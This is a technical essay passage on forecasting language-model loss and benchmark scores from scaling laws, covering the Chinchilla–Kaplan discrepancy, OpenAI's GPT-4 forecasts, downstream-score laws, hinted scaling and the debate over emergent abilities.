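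Developers had largely followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much data, would make better use of the same compute. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

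Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, as had been predicted before Chinchilla was trained. This was only a loose test of the formula, because other models smaller than Gopher might also have outperformed it. The two-variable formula gave 40 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's compute budget, but Chinchilla had 70 billion. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) report in *(Mis)Fitting* that a replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), could not recover that formula as published.

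Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs. The losses they measured partway through a run were higher than the model would have reached on a schedule planned to end at that point.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation and several others with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had in 2020 before correcting for batch size, then changed the method step by step. The table gives their results on one of two data sets. The last column applies each exponent to a thousandfold increase in compute.

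| Method | Exponent for model size | Growth in best model size |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 | 320 times |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.706 | 131 times |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 64 times |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 52 times |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 31 times |

The final layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, which for some small models was longer than the best length for the entire run. Learning rate decay made little difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had offered it as the explanation,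 and the last row matches their result without any decay.

These mistakes all affected small models most. An error that shrinks as models grow changes the fitted exponent, whereas halving every compute figure would have left it unchanged. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) similarly attributes much of the gap to leaving out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can process, in a study of mostly small models. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under those conditions, they got exponents close to the 2020 ones.

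Checking how well the 2020 line fit the data would not have revealed that it needed correcting. R², the usual measure of fit, equals 1 when a line passes through every point. On the data set in the table, Porian and colleagues got an R² of 0.999 for the reproduced 2020 line and 0.997 for the corrected one.

### The GPT-4 loss prediction

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting L(C) = aC^b + c to small models trained with the same methods. These used "at most 10,000x less compute", which presumably means that none used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's. Loss was measured on text from OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

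The accuracy of OpenAI's forecast is impressive because, over a 10,000-fold extrapolation, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the removable loss by almost 10%. OpenAI must have had a good estimate of the curve. It had also developed training methods that behave predictably across sizes to make such forecasts possible, so the forecast was partly a test of those methods. A developer who changes methods between the small runs and the large one has less reason to expect the same success.

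OpenAI published the result as a graph, without the fitted constants or the prediction error. It disclosed the forecast only afterwards and could have left a failed one unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how often such forecasts go wrong. Code from one company is also a narrow sample of text. OpenAI chose it because it was large and convenient, and chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures. To forecast GPT-4's coding scores, OpenAI also had to relate loss to success on particular problems.

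### How small the models can be

Few published scaling laws come with enough detail for outsiders to check them. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that 45 gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Most reported no meaningful check of the law, and most trained no model above a billion parameters. Researchers do not agree on how far a law can be extrapolated.

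Li and colleagues also fitted their own scaling laws, using models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they excluded models above about 100 million parameters, the predicted best number of tokens per parameter shifted considerably. The result also depended on the starting values they gave the fitting software, which often settled on a curve close to those values.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite this survey as showing that laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. They argue that the real problem is tuning. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 and 134 million, and saved models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and used the best results.

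With four combinations per model size, no law was visible. With 16, the law still could not be estimated reliably, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256.

Small models need so many attempts because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would therefore all miss that range about 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger one. Too little tuning raises small models' losses more than larger models', which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

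The extra tuning of the small models takes relatively little compute. If training data grows in proportion to parameter count, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

Lourie and colleagues found that different ways of counting parameters made little difference. This may be compatible with the explanations of the 2020 result, though it seems to contradict them. Lourie and colleagues judged a law by how well it predicted loss, whereas Porian and colleagues and Pearce and Song wanted the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, which small errors in loss can shift a long way. The refits by Li and colleagues also concern this split. They show that estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter can be unstable when they come from small models, but not that small models give bad forecasts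 of loss.

Li and colleagues also disagree with Lourie and colleagues about how to choose the learning rate. They recommend fixing it, or setting it by a formula, because picking the best of several values gave them less stable fits. They suspect that the best value lay between the ones they tried, at a distance that varied from model to model. Lourie and colleagues searched over 256 combinations, which should reduce that problem, and tested their law on a larger held-out model, so their evidence about loss is stronger.

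But their test did not extrapolate far. A model with 268 million parameters is eight times the size of the largest model in the fit and uses about 64 times the compute, far less than the 10,000-fold gap for GPT-4. Porian and colleagues extrapolated even less. Their 901-million-parameter model matched the predicted trend, but it used only about three times the compute of the largest runs in their main series.

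Even with careful tuning, small errors grow as predictions extend further beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to independent samples of their small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of the loss floor varied greatly.

This affected whether a transformer should normalise its internal values (keep them in a stable range) before or after each block of computation. When each design had its own fitted floor, normalising afterwards eventually had the lower predicted loss, at sizes beyond any tested. When both designs shared a floor, normalising before kept the lower predicted loss. The extrapolated curves alone couldn't have settled the question, but Lourie and colleagues sensibly favoured normalising before, because it did better at sizes near those tested and was easier to tune.

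### What a correct loss prediction leaves out

A developer who has predicted the loss exactly still doesn't know which abilities the model will have. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling laws concern only pretraining loss, and that most abilities tested through prompts don't appear at the model sizes they trained.

Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work that found models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes or designs differ. They checked this on several multiple-choice tests and found that both normalisation designs followed the same curve of accuracy against loss. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. The rule may have exceptions. Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better from examples in the prompt even at equal loss,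 though they used artificial data.

The curve from loss to accuracy differs between tasks, and on some tasks accuracy doesn't rise steadily as loss falls. A developer can measure this curve only down to the lowest loss that existing models have reached, and a larger run is usually meant to go lower. The curve also depends on the training data, so if the developer changes the mix of text for the large run, even the part already measured may no longer apply.

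## Predicting scores on a named test

A developer who can predict a large model's loss still has to work out what the model will score on a particular test. OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming

A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the problem's automatic checks. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over many problems, and found that the result roughly followed a power law:

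−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

C is training compute, P is a set of problems, and E_P is the average over that set. The positive constants α and k come from fitting the formula to small models. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates approach 100%. The averaging matters because a larger model occasionally does worse than a smaller one on an individual problem.

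This average of logarithms differs from the usual HumanEval score, which averages the pass rates themselves. Suppose one model passes one problem on 50% of its attempts and a second problem on 2%, while another model passes both on 10%. The two models have the same average logarithm, but their ordinary scores are 26% and 10%. Even an exact forecast of OpenAI's quantity would therefore leave some doubt about the ordinary score.

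Logarithms are also hard to use on difficult problems, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and measuring a rate of one in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of attempts. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

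OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished, using only information it had before training began. It reported that the prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 scored below the prediction. That miss is odd because small models' pass rates are easiest to measure on easy problems.

This is good evidence that a developer can forecast a skill its small models already have to some degree. It is much weaker evidence about new skills, since the 15 excluded problems were the ones small models rarely or never solved. OpenAI also published the curve for only one of the six groups and gave no figures for the size of the errors.

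OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. That standard is stricter than the one OpenAI met with GPT-4, when it registered a forecast for a single benchmark at some point before training ended.

### A forecast of GPT-4 from outside

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, a forecaster predicted that it would score 79.4% on MMLU. GPT-4 had finished training the previous August, but the forecaster had no access to OpenAI's data. The forecaster guessed the training compute, used a published scaling law to convert that guess into a predicted loss of 1.87, and read the score off a straight line fitted to earlier models' losses and MMLU scores.

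GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 7 points above the forecast of 79.4%. In a review after the release, the forecaster called the prediction fairly accurate because the miss was only 8.1% of the true score. A commenter objected that the forecast had predicted about 50% too many mistakes, since it implied wrong answers to 20.6% of the questions and GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong. The commenter's measure is more informative for a score this close to 100%. The forecast was still better than a naive one that repeated the previous record of 75.2%, which would have missed by 11 points.

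At least part of the error came from the guess about compute. The forecaster assumed 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. The predicted score was also very sensitive to small changes in loss. Working backwards from GPT-4's actual score, the forecaster got a loss of about 1.85, only 0.02 below the predicted loss.

### From compute to loss to score

Developers can make the same two steps more carefully. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe how Meta did so for its Llama 3 models. Meta first related training compute to the models' loss on the correct answers to a multiple-choice test, which is lower when a model gives those answers a higher probability. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the second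 step as

score ≈ a·σ(b·(L − l₀)) + c

where L is the loss and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The constant c is the score from guessing, a is the height of the rise, l₀ is the loss halfway up, and b sets the steepness. Since scores rise as loss falls, b is negative.

Bhagia and colleagues (2024) fitted both steps using a "model ladder", a series of small models trained with little compute, and extrapolated the trend to a larger model. Their method applies to tests on which a model ranks a fixed set of answers by probability. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which loss to use when a model has to write a program or a free-form answer.

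An invented example shows how an error in the predicted loss affects the predicted score. Suppose a test has four options per question, with a = 0.75, b = −10, l₀ = 0.9 and c = 0.25. If the developer predicts a loss of 0.80, the predicted score is 80%. If the loss turns out to be 0.85, the score is 72%, so an error of 0.05 in the loss causes an error of 8 points in the score. The same error at a loss of 1.30 would change the score by less than one point, because the curve is almost flat there. But a developer whose small models all have losses around 1.30 can't use their scores to fit the curve, because scores from the flat part don't show where the rise will begin or how steep it will be.

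### Whether equal loss means equal ability

The two-step method assumes that a model's loss determines its score. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested a related assumption on more than 6,000 checkpoints (snapshots of models saved during training). They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to tests such as MMLU, then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the new models followed the same curve.

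Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from the same text shifted it slightly. The curve hardly moved after replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, or after changing the model's size, the training algorithm's settings or the amount of text the model reads at once. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will have closely matched test performance.

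Performance here means loss on the correct answers, not accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Mamba's loss fell along the expected curve while its accuracy never rose above chance. This can happen because a model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one, and the right option can become more probable without becoming the most probable.

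Equal loss on the same data makes similar test results likely but doesn't guarantee them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on other tasks.

### From compute straight to the score

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, leave out the loss and relate accuracy directly to compute:

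−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy on a test, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each test. The formula resembles OpenAI's law for HumanEval, but it uses the logarithm of the overall accuracy instead of averaging the logarithms for each problem. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the accuracy as (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1.

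Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scores 40% on a test with four options per question, and a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP scores 58.5%. The rescaled scores are 0.20 and 0.447, and their negative natural logarithms are 1.61 and 0.805. Ten times more compute halves the negative logarithm, so α is about 0.30. For a model trained with 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the predicted negative logarithm is 0.805/6.7^0.30, or about 0.455. This corresponds to a rescaled score of 0.634 and an ordinary score of about 73%. If the model does score 73%, a forecast of no improvement on 58.5% would be about 14 points too low.

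Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7. They ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and measured accuracy on 12 tests. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict accuracy on larger, held-out runs. The mean absolute error was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. On LBPP, another set of programming problems, the error was 1.5 points, but scores were so low that this was 13% of the score on average.

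A more flexible formula, with a bend in the curve, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the 12 tests, so the evidence for preferring the simpler one is weak. The direct law has a larger advantage over the two-step method. In a separate comparison, its average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted loss that grow in the second step. They add that the two-step curves often fitted the small runs better but still extrapolated worse. On average, though, the direct law fitted the small runs better in their results, so the two-step method may have extrapolated worse partly because its curves fitted those runs less well.

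The direct law also depends on the training text. Krajewski and colleagues included 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning problems in their main mix so that they could follow progress in those subjects. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, the law still fitted eight of the tests, but the models performed at chance level on code and mathematics. The accurate forecasts for HumanEval and GSM8K were therefore for abilities that the main mix was deliberately chosen to train.

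### How many tests follow a simple curve

Two further New York University papers on this question share authors with the study of small-model tuning in the previous section. In the first, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, came to a far gloomier conclusion than Krajewski and colleagues. They re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for models trained on several collections of text. Gadre and colleagues had found that average error over many tasks falls in a regular way as loss falls. The formula is

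y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x measures prediction error on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie and colleagues looked at the 46 tasks one by one and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern or had no trend at all. The regular average had hidden all of this.

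They also found that the choice of held-out text could reverse a comparison between training sets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on programming code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner. The CoQA scores were the same in both cases, but the losses differed, so a different training set appeared to give the better score at a given loss.

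The format of a test and the range of losses the models covered could both affect whether scores followed a trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre's group and Magnusson's group had used. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in Magnusson's results but went up and down in Gadre's, where the questions had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only Gadre's models showed a trend, because Magnusson's covered too narrow a range of losses.

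The results of Lourie and colleagues conflict with those of Krajewski and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This excludes the flat stretch before a test score starts to rise, where sudden jumps cause most trouble. They acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above some amount of compute, which differs between tests. A developer whose models all still score near chance can't use the law, and it doesn't predict when scores will start to rise.

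The two groups also counted different things as success. Lourie and colleagues judged whether the scores lay close to a straight line after they transformed the loss. They classed tasks with S-shaped curves as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, whereas the law Krajewski and colleagues used is itself S-shaped. The 39% is the share of tasks with a regular pattern, not a forecasting success rate, because Lourie and colleagues didn't hold out large models and try to predict their scores.

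Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and chose 12 popular tests, while the 46 tasks included some from BIG-bench, a more varied collection. Together, the papers suggest that forecasts of scores at a few times more compute can be accurate to within a few points, provided the recipe stays the same and the score has already begun to rise. The papers don't give developers a way to tell beforehand whether scores on a new test will be this predictable.

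### Learning the curve from other training runs

Because of these irregular patterns, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict how a language model's test scores will develop during training. The network was trained on data from 144 public runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, it receives the scores so far and the probabilities that the model gives to a large sample of tokens, and it predicts the later scores with a range for each.

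On 66 tasks, the network's mean absolute error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that predict score from loss. The network's ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. When Hu and colleagues left 13 of the tasks out of the network's training, its error on them was slightly lower, so it can predict scores on tests it wasn't trained on. In predicting which of two runs would end with the better score on a task, the network was right 76.6% of the time and the S-shaped curves 63.7%.

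The network predicts the last 80% of each run's scores from the first 20%, so a developer must pay for a fifth of the training before getting a forecast. Hu and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curves without early scores from the run, but they did use the run's true later losses, which a real forecaster would have to predict. A version of the network that was given only the earlier scores achieved about 90% of the improvement. Early scores therefore seem to be very informative, but they can't help a developer decide whether to start a run, only whether to stop it.

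The average also hides some weak results. On BoolQ, the network's predictions were off by 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always predicting the mean score from the training data. All 66 tasks are multiple choice, and Hu and colleagues warn that results may differ on tasks where a model writes its own answer.

### Tests with written answers

None of the 46 tasks in Gadre's results required a written answer either, according to Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They studied two tests that do, GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and let each model attempt each problem many times. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. They fitted

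−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

where all three constants depend on the number of attempts.

Allowing more attempts makes weak models easier to measure. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a pass rate of 0.1% with one attempt, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 10,000. With the fewest attempts, the fitted value of E₀ on GSM8K was about 2. Taken literally, this means no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above about 14%. With 100 attempts or more, E₀ was close to zero and the apparent ceiling disappeared. GPT-4, which was trained in another way, scored 92% on GSM8K, so such a ceiling is a poor guide to how differently trained models will perform.

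Schaeffer and colleagues then backtested the law by fitting it to models trained with less compute and predicting the GSM8K result of the model trained with the most, about 2 × 10²² FLOP. For one attempt or 100, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30. Even then, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate was still around 10% for one attempt or 100. If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that size could put the forecast as low as 3.7% or as high as 6.7%.

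Researchers have also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a correct reference solution. The constants in the formula they fitted barely changed, even when they used models with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. But its forecasts were no better overall, and a developer using it before training would first have to predict the probability that the target model will give to the reference solutions.

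### Tests that small models fail

All these laws work poorly when the small models score close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. OpenAI removed the hardest problems, and Krajewski and colleagues removed the weakest runs. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps both and makes the test easier. One of its methods shows the model the first part of a worked solution, another shows the whole solution with some words hidden, and a third lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token.

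They found that scores rise smoothly as the hints get stronger, and that a stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. Their formula treats the two as interchangeable:

score = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and H is the strength of the hint, with zero for no hint. F, L and A set the lowest and highest possible scores, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, raising H by 1 would have the same effect as raising C by 2, which means using 100 times more compute. The forecaster fits the formula to small models' scores at every hint level, then predicts the large model's score by entering its compute and setting H to zero.

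The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, the models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the method with a stronger model, fitted their formula to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points.

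An ordinary law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted it to just the three smallest models, it predicted too high a score. Scores near zero contain so little information that the choice of models determined whether the forecast was too high or too low.

Hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across GSM8K, AIME (a competition mathematics test) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects). The main comparisons include only cases in which some models scored zero and others scored above zero. The method was designed for these cases, where ordinary laws do worst.

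The Delphi result covers the same 1,000-fold gap in compute as OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, on a test that the small models almost always failed. But it is a backtest, since the largest model already existed, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after seeing how scores varied with hints and compute. The method also needs a set of questions with known solutions, so it can't forecast an ability nobody has written a test for.

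## Sudden jumps and reversals in test scores

Most methods of forecasting a test score need small models that already do somewhat better than guessing. On some tests, every small model scores at chance but a larger one does well. On others, scores fall as models grow. Researchers disagree about how many of the jumps come from the scoring rule, which matters because a forecaster might have been able to predict those.

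### Abilities missing from small models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating smaller models' scores isn't enough to predict such an ability, because scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size and then rise well above chance.

One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-bench, which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. The score then rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until about 10²³ FLOP. A forecaster who used the compute at GPT-3's jump to predict LaMDA's would therefore have been wrong by a factor of about five.

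Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that GPT-3's architecture or next-token objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and the same basic design as GPT-3, scored above chance after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, a result that their explanation gave little reason to expect.

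The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, but GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model did not, even though both used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and changes in architecture may explain the difference.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and the tester gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

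| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of correct tokens rises by about a quarter, while the all-or-nothing score rises more than eightfold. The model in the first row gets half its tokens right, but it would score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten, so it would seem to have no ability.

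In general, if the loss per token falls as a power law, a model with N parameters has a chance of exp(−(N/c)^α) of getting a single token right, where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Its accuracy on answers of L tokens is then about [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L. This formula treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge is not really true, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

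They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under all-or-nothing scoring. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as the formula implies.

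Schaeffer and his co-authors found that two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-bench. One is exact match, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the right option has the highest probability, and none otherwise. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench results use these two rules. It is more convincing that several of LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer's team replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities themselves.

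Schaeffer told HAI, Stanford's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". That claim goes further than his evidence. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss on the right answer fell while the scores were still near chance, but they pointed out that this didn't tell them when the scores would start to rise.

Users often need the whole answer to be right, so forecasters can't simply switch to a more lenient scoring rule. They can instead extrapolate a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the error rate per token, and convert the result into a score for whole answers. Suppose a model's error rate per token halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and two small models, one trained with ten times the compute of the other, have error rates of 40% and 20%. They would get 0.6% and 11% of ten-token answers entirely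 right. After two more tenfold increases, the error rate should be 5% and the score about 60%. A straight line through the first two scores would predict only 31%.

The converted forecast is still sensitive to small errors. If the error rate per token is 7% instead of 5%, the score is 48% instead of 60%. Taking logarithms has a similar smoothing effect, since the logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p. This may partly explain why OpenAI could extrapolate the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval.

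### From log probability to multiple-choice accuracy

The length of the answer can't explain a jump on a test where the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which multiple-choice scores become hard to predict. They used models from five families and 12 benchmarks, and followed each question through the calculation of its score:

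1. The model assigns a log probability to the right option, out of everything it could write next.
2. The tester converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. The tester ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
4. The model scores 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't.

At each step, the researchers measured how strongly each question's result correlated with training compute. One measure was rank correlation, which equals 1 if more compute always goes with a higher value. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step, converting to ordinary probabilities, left the rank correlation unchanged because it keeps the models in the same order. The third step brought the wrong options into the calculation, and only about 40% of questions then had a correlation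 above 0.75. The last step lowered the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives the right option a probability of 1% and the three wrong ones 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. The right option has half of the total for the four options, so the model answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 4% and the wrong ones 5%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The right option is now four times as probable, but its share of the total for the four options has dropped to 40%, and the model answers incorrectly because one wrong option is more probable.

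On a question with four options, the model is always right if it gives the correct option more than 50% of the probability, and always wrong if it gives it less than 25%. In between, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. At 40%, the model is right if the wrong options have 20% each and wrong if one of them has all 60%. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore needs to know how probable the most likely wrong option will be on each question.

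Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows. This makes sense if models learn which answers are plausible as well as which are correct. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these differences, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the model's answer or have no effect. One possible remedy is fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but the researchers leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

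These results also weaken the 2023 argument about the Brier score, because a score can rise smoothly on average and still be hard to predict from compute. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score avoided the further loss of predictability at the last step, but not the earlier loss caused by the wrong options.

The correlations describe existing models and do not directly measure the size of forecasting errors. The average score on a test can also follow a more regular trend than scores on its individual questions, although Lourie and colleagues found that only 39% of tasks followed a simple curve.

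### Thresholds in the loss

Some jumps remain after the scoring rule changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

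On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.

Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring rule had caused the jumps on MMLU and C-Eval. They measured the probability that models gave to the right option, which can change gradually, and found that this probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

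The Brier score did improve before that point. This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all the options, so a model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. Until the loss reached the threshold, the models did no better than this. They could have improved by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning anything about which answers were right. A Brier curve can therefore be smooth even when there is a real threshold, so a smooth curve is not always evidence of gradual learning.

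Du and colleagues trained 28 of their models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on no more than 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed close to chance on the four tests. Nobody could have located the threshold from those scores alone, although fine-tuning small models on the task may reveal some abilities early. A test's format doesn't predict whether it has a threshold either, since RACE, a reading test, is also multiple-choice and its scores rose steadily from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that thresholds appear on the harder tests.

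Once one model has passed a threshold, a developer can estimate how much compute another model with the same training data would need to reach it. In the invented scaling law from earlier, the loss is 2C^(−0.1) + 2, where C is compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. A model needs about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP to reach a loss of 2.70 and about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP to reach 2.65, so an error of 0.05 in the threshold changes the estimate by roughly a factor of two. Developers who use different training text or a different tokenizer can't apply the figure of 2.2 directly.

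### Luck in training

Two training runs with the same design and data can have different results because training starts from random parameters and presents the text in a random order. The developer sets both with a number called the seed, and rarely trains a large model with more than one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used many seeds and found that models often fell into two groups, one that had learned an ability and one that hadn't.

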